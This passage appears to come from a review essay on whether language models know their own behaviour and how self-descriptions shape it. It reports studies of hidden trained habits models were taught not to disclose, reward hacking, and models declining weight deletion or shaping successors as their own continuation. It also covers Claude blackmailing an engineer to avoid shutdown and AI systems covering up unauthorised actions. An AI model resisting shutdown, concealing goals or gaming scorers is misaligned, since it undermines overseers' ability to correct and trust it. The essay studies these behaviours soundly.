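| Code | After the bad examples | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After the corrected examples | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, but after the trivia correction they fell much further than the harm scores did. The largest trivia model's harm score returned to 0.18, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about 0.55, yet the self-ratings of all three averaged only 0.14. The harm score counts only the worst of ten replies, so it is hard to compare directly with a self-rating. But Vaugrante and colleagues scored the models the same way before the correction, when the two numbers were close. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the smaller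 models were mostly repaired.

General knowledge about AI systems can't explain why the self-ratings rose, because the models had read the same text about AI before and after the training. The rise may still be another effect of the training. A model that has become inclined to give vicious replies might call itself evil for the same reason it insults people, without any record of how it behaves.

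### One change or two

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change can make a model describe its habits. They first limited fine-tuning to a very small adjustment in a single layer, which worked nearly as well as adjusting all the layers. They then left the model's weights unchanged and added a single vector to its activations. In one version, they chose the vector to make the model produce the responses in the training examples, such as insecure code. With this vector, 87% of the model's answers about its code were correct, compared with 85% after the single-layer adjustment. For risky choices, both figures were 100%.

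So a vector chosen to produce the behaviour also produced the description. The published scores measure only the descriptions, so they don't show how fully the vector reproduced the behaviour. The models also did not gain a general ability to observe themselves. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and adding the risk vector made a model call its code insecure only about 20% of the time.

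The description may therefore be a second effect of the same change. If the vector simply represents risk, adding it would make the model more likely both to pick the gamble when choosing between rewards and to produce the word "risk". Similarly, a fever can make someone shiver and say that she is cold, but she doesn't need to notice the shivering to say so. We could check this by asking the altered model how much risk people and other AI systems like to take. If it called all of them risk-seeking, its answer about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

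In some cases, accurate description takes further learning. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. When Gregor Samsa chooses a washing machine, for example, he gives a certain weight to noise, another to price, and so on for five attributes. If pᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is its value, scaled so that its range runs from 0 to 1, he prefers the machine with the higher total

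p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

The researchers picked the weights at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training examples showed only the choices. They then worked out the weights implied by the model's choices and compared them with those the model reported in a separate session.

| Training steps | Match between choices and the true weights | Match between reports and choices |
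|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Here the accurate description came late in learning, well after the skill. During the extra training, the information about preferences seems to have moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this was early enough for the model to use its existing machinery to put the information into words. In support of this, a smaller model reported its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

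Models that reported accurately also relied on more of the same weights for choosing and reporting. The similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 in these models and 0.08 in the others. This overlap is compatible with a self-model, because a report can only be introspective if it depends on what it describes. Information that a model can use both to choose and to report is closer to being explicit. The process resembles the redescription that Karmiloff-Smith saw in children.

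But the preferences belonged to fictional characters, so the model may have learned about Gregor Samsa much as it learns about anyone else. Gemma models also did not show the delay, and Qwen's early reports were much better when it could reason before answering.

### Knowledge of oneself or of AI assistants

Experimenters had trained a strong new habit into each of these models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead studied how well models know their ordinary behaviour. They tested nine models from six laboratories. Three were tested both with and without reasoning, giving twelve entries in total. Nine evaluations covered behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules.

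Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a particular behaviour in different situations. In one, the model answered an exam question correctly, the user objected, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave up its answer. They did this for many academic subjects and asked the model to predict its rate for each. The correlation between predicted and actual rates across subjects shows whether the model can predict which subjects it gives in on most often.

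When models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Sometimes a model failed to predict the behaviour at all. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time.

More information improved the models' predictions about themselves, but it helped other predictors at least as much. The table compares these predictions with answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and with predictions from other models.

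| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their reports about themselves) |
| The model's own record in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (a separate model given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their reports about themselves) |

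Averaging other models' behaviour predicted a model's own behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, without asking it anything. This is not a fair benchmark for self-knowledge, because it mostly reflects what models have in common. On a test of which subjects are hard, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so self-reports had little model-specific behaviour to capture. On tests of whether an agent follows a company's rules, about 97% of the reliable variation was model-specific, yet self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. However, those tests involve long conversations, which are hard to predict from the opening.

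Blandfort and Pawar also ruled out noisy measurement as an explanation. They calculated how well a perfect predictor could do given the noise in each measured rate, and dropped cases in which even a perfect predictor would have failed. When models were shown the exact questions, their answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

The study applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge in people, which is that they must know more about themselves than an outsider could guess. On average, the language models failed it. The largest models did not do detectably better, though the study could have missed a small improvement. Asking about "you" had one consistent effect. When a high rate was harmful, models estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general.

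These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in overall harmfulness, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within a single model. A model could detect that training has made it harmful without knowing that it gives in more often on law than on chemistry.

### Teaching a model its own record

If a model doesn't know its own tendencies, developers could measure them and train the model on the results. But this training can change the tendencies. Say a model M₀ has the behavioural record B(M₀). Fine-tuning on that record produces a new model, M₁, which has learned to describe B(M₀) but now behaves according to B(M₁). Its description is accurate only if

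B(M₁) = B(M₀)

The developers could measure M₁ and train again, but that may change the behaviour again.

Blandfort and Pawar gave four models one round of training on records of how readily each model agreed with various kinds of statement. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. On the researchers' measure, the tendency shifted by 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and by only 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B. Llama's predictions therefore partly described how it had behaved before the training.

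Part of the apparent gain on other tests also arose because training had made Llama more typical of other models. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22, but predictions based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.13. The remaining gain of 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge.

Training a model to predict a single reply worked better. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, rose from 46% to 74%, but its knowledge of its general tendencies hardly changed (0.18 before and 0.19 after). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network already represents its next reply while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect this information to the answer. A tendency across many situations may not be represented anywhere in a single pass through the network. They have not yet tested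 this idea by looking inside the models.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B and gave each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one adapter, a removable set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its own habit.

The adapter also worked on models it had not been trained on. One test set contains 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, that their developers had trained them not to disclose. With the adapter attached, 50 of them described their habit correctly at least some of the time. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, the adapter raised the rate of correct descriptions from below 10% at every size to 38% in the smallest model and 77% in the largest.

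Developers can remove the adapter, so it need not change the behaviour it helps to describe. But the adapter resembles a probe that outputs text, which makes it less clear that the model knows its own habits. The model contained the information but could rarely put it into words without the adapter.

The adapter also did more to help a model list its habits than explain them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim that connected them.

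### Acting on confidence

General knowledge about AI assistants is less useful for predicting states that vary from question to question, such as a model's confidence in an answer. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models use this confidence by having them play games based on the opt-out tests that researchers give to monkeys.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a hard question itself or leave it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is for the pair to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

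Most recent models did this to some extent. After Ackerman allowed for visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic and length of the question, the correlation between a model's choice and whether it had answered correctly before never exceeded 0.3. A more sensitive measure used the spread of probabilities the model had given to the possible answers. Its correlation with the choice reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

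Models often relied on misleading cues instead. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member alone, and only on two of the four sets of questions, by 5 and 9 percentage points.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer, and has to give a different answer. It can do this reliably only if it can tell what it would normally say. For comparison, Ackerman sometimes told the model only that its earlier answer had been lost. Some models changed their answers more often when asked to, but at best about half as much as they should have. Neither guessing, choosing implausible options, nor answering more erratically could explain the increase in three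 OpenAI models.

So some models have a modest self-model that they can use before they act. The models tested all date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how well models from late 2026 would do.

### Noticing a planted concept

Researchers cannot easily check what a model reports about its momentary states, because they don't know the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids this problem by creating the state. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector to those activations on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

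Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own output. The report must also come from a representation of the state as one of the model's own. A model that is pushed towards the word "love" and writes "I am thinking about love" does not meet this last condition. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, and counted a success only if the model said so before naming the concept.

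Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Another experiment tested whether Claude uses such information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread earlier, Claude tended to accept the word as its own. Like the people who defended a photograph they had rejected, it took responsibility for a choice it had not made. But whether it accepted the word depended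 on its earlier internal state, so it was apparently checking something like a record of its intentions.

### Whether models notice only that something is odd

In the detection experiment, injecting a thought also makes the trial unusual, so a model could report an injected thought after noticing only that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials that left the activations alone but said in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they could not tell these trials from the ones with injected thoughts.

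Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models in this way, so the objection may not apply to those models. They also argue that even a model that passed their test might not be monitoring itself. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network became too large. This rule would often be right without representing the network's state as such. They think stronger evidence would have to show a monitoring process inside the network that researchers can separate from the processes it monitors.

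Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that was harder to pass if the model had only a vague sense that something was wrong. Their prompt contained ten marked words. They injected a concept at one of these words or at none, and the model had to say where the injection was or answer "none". Three small models named the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, Llama-3.1-8B also named a place in 37% of the trials without an injection.

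The researchers then traced the answer to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. The "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change at all, and the "router heads" affect which place it names. When the researchers combined router activity from an injection at one word with gate activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the place indicated by the routers. When they reset the gate heads, the model tended to answer "none" even though the routers still carried the location.

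Zou and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that detecting an anomaly inside oneself is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into words. This is a reasonable definition, and their circuit is a step towards the separable process that Singh and colleagues asked for. But the circuit is only known to report disturbances that researchers introduce, and it may not give the model any information about its normal activity.

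The information it uses is also very easy to obtain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They tested saved copies of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish it at many stages of training. The table compares the model's answers with a probe's. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

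| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37% of the time even before training, when the weights were random. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace later in the text even in an untrained network. Training may only have had to connect this trace to the answer, which requires much less than a general ability to inspect oneself. The results also depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed. When they chose a slightly later one, the finished model was right only 38% of the time.

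### Telling a self-model from a theory of AI assistants

If two models have read the same text but behave differently, self-models should lead them to describe themselves differently, while a general theory of AI assistants learned from that text should not. Researchers could therefore train two copies of a model to have opposite preferences, chosen at random so that nothing in the text would reveal them. They could then ask each copy about itself, the other copy and AI assistants in general. If training changed only a copy's description of itself, the change could not come from a general theory or from a vector that made everything seem risky.

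A report that comes from a self-model should also stay the same when irrelevant parts of the prompt change. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) tested this by asking three models how they would answer if someone pushed their activations towards, say, joy. The prompt also included examples of answers produced under a different emotion, such as anger. The models' predictions shifted towards those examples, although the question was still about joy. The shift was small, at most about 14% of the largest possible shift (in Llama), but it suggests that the models were partly copying the examples rather than predicting their own states.

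The Delegate Game shows how to test whether a model uses its self-reports to make decisions. Studies of trained habits have mostly asked models to describe or rate themselves, not to make decisions that depend on those reports. Researchers could tell a model trained to gamble that a client wants to avoid losses, then let it either choose the client's investments or pass the job to a more cautious colleague. They could give the same choice to a copy without the gambling training. If the trained model delegated more often than the copy, it would be using its description of itself to decide. If it called itself risk-seeking but kept the job, the description would probably be only a second effect of its training.

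## Language models taught a description of themselves first

Most studies of language models' self-knowledge train a habit into a model and then ask the model about it, so the description comes after the behaviour. A few groups have reversed the order by training a model on statements about what it is, without telling it what to do, and then checking whether its choices change. If they change as the statements imply, the description cannot be just a summary of what the model already did. Bongard's four-legged robot also modelled itself before it could walk, but it had to work out its own description instead of being given one.

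### Five definitions of "I"

When a language model writes "I", the word could refer to its file of trained weights, to the process producing the reply, or to something else. The difference matters if someone proposes to delete the file. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained 25 versions of five open models, pairing each model with each of five definitions of "I".

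| Definition | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | This exact set of trained parameters | When no copy of it exists anywhere |
| Instance | This running process and its current context | When the process ends, even if someone saves the context |
| Family | The whole line of versions and successors | When the line has no members left |
| Goal | The outcome the model is working towards | When no system pursues it |
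| Preference | The model's stable dispositions | When nothing has them any more |

For each definition, the training set held 1,200 short dialogues about what the model is, what would make it a different individual and when it ends. Another language model checked that no answer expressed a preference, intention or value judgement, or claimed consciousness. A model could therefore learn from these dialogues that it would end if its weights disappeared, but not that this would be bad.

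Hao and Ho then asked each model to approve or decline a change that would end one of the five things. In the weights version, an operator wants to install new parameters and delete all copies of the old ones. Both sets meet the team's requirements, so the model has no practical reason to refuse. The table shows how often the models declined, averaged across all five.

| What the change would end | Original models | Models taught that this is "I" | Models taught the other four definitions |
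|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preference | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The paper reports that, compared with the original models, resistance rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. But the appendix rates from which these averages come give changes from the original models of +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6. The published figures are much closer to the gap between the last two columns.

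That gap is still informative, because all the trained versions received the same amount and style of training and differed only in the definition. The training also did not make models protective in general. In 14 of the 20 cases involving something a model had not learned to call "I", models declined less often after training. Models that identified with their family declined to have their parameters deleted 5% of the time, down from 53% before training. The training seems to have made models more willing to accept most changes, but much less so when the change would end the thing they now identified with.

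The averages over the five models hide large differences. OpenAI's gpt-oss originally refused to answer most of these questions, so its starting rate for goals is based on only nine answers. Without it, the average changes from the original models are +21, +29, +41, +16 and 0. The last rate had little room to rise because the other four models already declined 98% of the time. In the instance test, Gemma did the opposite of what the definition predicts. It originally always declined to have its process ended, but after learning that it was that process, it declined only 22% of the time.

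In a second test, the models chose three features to carry over to a new deployment and ranked them. Models taught that they were their weights ranked the exact parameters first in 90% of answers, up from 5% before training.

### Copies and successors

A file of weights can survive as a second copy, which a person usually cannot. Hao and Ho used this difference to test whether the models had learned what the definitions imply. They told each model about another deployment identical to it in every respect and asked whether that deployment was the same individual. They also proposed shutting the model down, deleting its parameters and giving its work to either the identical deployment or an unrelated one. Finally, they asked it to approve making an extra copy of itself or of an unrelated system, though neither copy would be useful.

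| Definition | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
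| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

The first column of results is close to a test of memory, since the weights models had been taught that anything with the same parameters was them. The replacement results are the best evidence in the study. A model that had only learned to object to the deletion of its parameters would have declined both replacements. The weights models usually accepted deletion when the same parameters would survive elsewhere, and usually declined it when they would not. The instance models, whose process would end either way, declined both. The models apparently used the definition to make a decision that their training had not covered.

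The evidence that these definitions make models want to copy themselves is weaker. Approval rose for unrelated systems too. The original models already favoured copying themselves by 15 points, and the four definitions that allow for copies raised this only to between 20 and 27 points. Gemma again moved in the opposite direction, with its approval of a copy of itself falling from 69% to at most 12% under these four definitions.

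Hao and Ho also let the models configure a more capable successor. The original models nearly always made it a separate individual that followed the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained the successor as their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario gives no instruction about this and leaves the decision to the model.

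When the models could adjust the successor's training material, they usually increased the share that taught their own definition. Even the instance models did so 69% of the time, although no successor could be the same running process. Hao and Ho argue that these choices were aimed at continuing the model itself and not just at spreading a belief. In another test, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences almost always gave the successor that same feature, and very rarely taught their definition to a successor without it. But three of the models made similar choices when configuring a successor for an unrelated system, so the choices may only reflect a preference for keeping an existing configuration.

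### Claiming to be conscious

These definitions changed what "I" refers to. Chua and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models to say they were conscious. As Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) recount in *When AI Says It Feels*, the models then expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having their reasoning monitored, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and said they deserved moral consideration. The training text contained none of this. The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. The shift was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

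Claiming to be conscious probably led the models to express the other preferences because they were trained on human writing, in which someone who is conscious usually also wants to go on living and dislikes being watched. This is good evidence that changing one part of a self-description can change others, but weaker evidence about action, because most of what shifted was what the models said they wanted.

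Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for giving human-like answers to questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" and looked for effects on unrelated tasks. Extra training of any kind tends to make a model slightly worse, so they compared these models with others trained on the same questions with the rewards reversed. The models rewarded for human-like answers gave in less to users who pushed them towards an answer, but did worse on a test of truthfulness. The first effect is not very surprising, because the training may have taught firmness directly. One group of training questions was about resistance to change, including whether the model felt resistant when someone denied its opinion.

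### Training a model to recognise its own writing

A self-model can be an ability, such as recognising one's own writing, rather than a set of statements. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise their own writing and measured the effect on emergent misalignment, the general harmfulness that Vaugrante and colleagues had produced with wrong trivia answers and insecure code.

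They first found that this fine-tuning usually disrupts a model's account of itself. When they asked the fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many unrelated answers and often failed to name their real developer. The models also became little better than chance at telling their own summaries of news articles from another model's.

The researchers then trained models on 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by an early version of Claude, with the right answer marked. They did this either after the harmful fine-tuning, to see whether it would undo the damage, or beforehand, to see whether it would protect the model.

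Training a model to recognise its own writing repaired misbehaviour no better than ordinary training did. GPT-4.1's average score across four tests of misbehaviour had risen from 0.03 to 0.49. Self-recognition training brought the score down to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. In Qwen, self-recognition was the least effective of the four repairs.

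Self-recognition training worked better as protection. In GPT-4.1, it was the only kind of prior training that reduced misbehaviour on all four tests. In Qwen, prior training on correct financial or medical advice worsened the damage from later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition training was not the most effective in every case, but it never did substantial harm.

Tagade and colleagues also marked the answers at random, so that a model learned nothing reliable about which writing was its own. In both open models, this training made emergent misalignment worse, whether it came before or after the harmful examples. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure them. They conclude that a disrupted self-model helps to cause the misbehaviour. This is plausible, but training on random answers might do damage whatever the question. Testing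 random labels on a question unrelated to the model, such as which article is older, would help to check this.

Another of their experiments is closer to teaching a description. They fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on what a misaligned GPT-4.1 had written about itself. The original became slightly more misaligned than the model that had written the text, while descriptions written by the original model did not cause misalignment. The meaning of the text may not be the cause, though, because models can pass traits to one another through data that does not mention those traits.

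### Teaching Claude about its character

Anthropic has used self-descriptions to train its commercial models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover cases where Claude acts by itself with tools. They think the model then falls back on what it learned from its original training text, where many of the AI characters come from science fiction and behave badly.

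They tried to change that expectation with two kinds of text. One kind discussed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should act and why. The other was stories about AIs that behave well, often in ordinary difficult conversations. None of the stories were written to resemble the blackmail test. A large set of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In an experiment with smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

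The researchers had first tried training on about 10,000 examples in which Claude declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included Claude's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But training on these examples did not improve the model's results in separate audits, so it may have improved the test score more than the model's general behaviour. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate just as far and produced better audit results.

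These results support the idea that a description can shape behaviour in situations it does not mention, but the constitution is full of values and intentions, which Hao and Ho had carefully excluded. Many of the stories were also about AIs in general, so they may have changed the model's idea of how an AI character behaves without changing its idea of itself.

Two further findings suggest that a model can learn a good deal about Claude's character without applying all of it to itself. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. After the constitution training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

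Anthropic has since become more cautious about how well such training generalizes. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. By then, Anthropic had applied the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

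The effect of a description may also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on documents that linked being a helpful and honest AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. However, the documents contained far more text than the questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage had disappeared. Claude's training used far more text and continued to reward good behaviour afterwards, which may be why its effects lasted longer.

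### Whether the description does the work

Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues defend the view that self-models cause behaviour in *The Artificial Self* (2026). Hao and Ho describe them as arguing that where a model draws the boundary of its self can change its behaviour as much as changing its goals can. In one of their tests, an assistant with a goal has to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. The instructions identified the model with its weights, a character or a whole family of models, for example, and changing this identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal did. The researchers also showed that a fine-tuned character could direct its own transfer into a fresh set of weights.

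Putting the description in the instructions also rules out the possibility that the same fine-tuning produced both a new self-description and a new behaviour. The weights stay the same and only the description differs, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the description.

A sceptic can still object that the behaviour in these studies is only text. In Hao and Ho's scenarios, the model writes that it approves or declines, and nothing happens as a result. A model might write that it declines to have its weights deleted and then do nothing to prevent the deletion. The Claude tests come closer to action, because the model can use tools and send the blackmail email, though only in a simulated company. Neither study shows that a new self-description would change what a model does during months of real work.

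The models may also be playing a role. A model that has learned to say "I am my weights" might answer as it would expect such a character to answer in a story. The description would still control the model's behaviour, as a script determines what an actor says, but it might not be a self-model. If a model drops the description as soon as it is given another name, the description is of a part the model can play, and the model's own tendencies may be quite different.

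Another objection is that the new definition may have redirected an existing tendency in the models towards self-protection. Hao and Ho removed every preference from their dialogues, but they could not remove what the models had already learned from human writing, in which people mostly try to avoid death. The original models also declined to have their weights deleted about half the time. If the definition redirected an existing tendency, it would still be a cause of the choice, but the paper's conclusion that self-propagation can arise "with no goal at all" would be weaker.

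An agent that has never read human text cannot have learned this tendency from it. We would not expect the Sokoban agent's moves to change if it were given a sentence about what it is. Training the foraging agent to report its own position did help it, but it learned to do this while learning to forage, so the self-model and the skill could develop together. Learning a self-description first and acting on it later may be possible only for systems that have already learned from human text what such a description implies.
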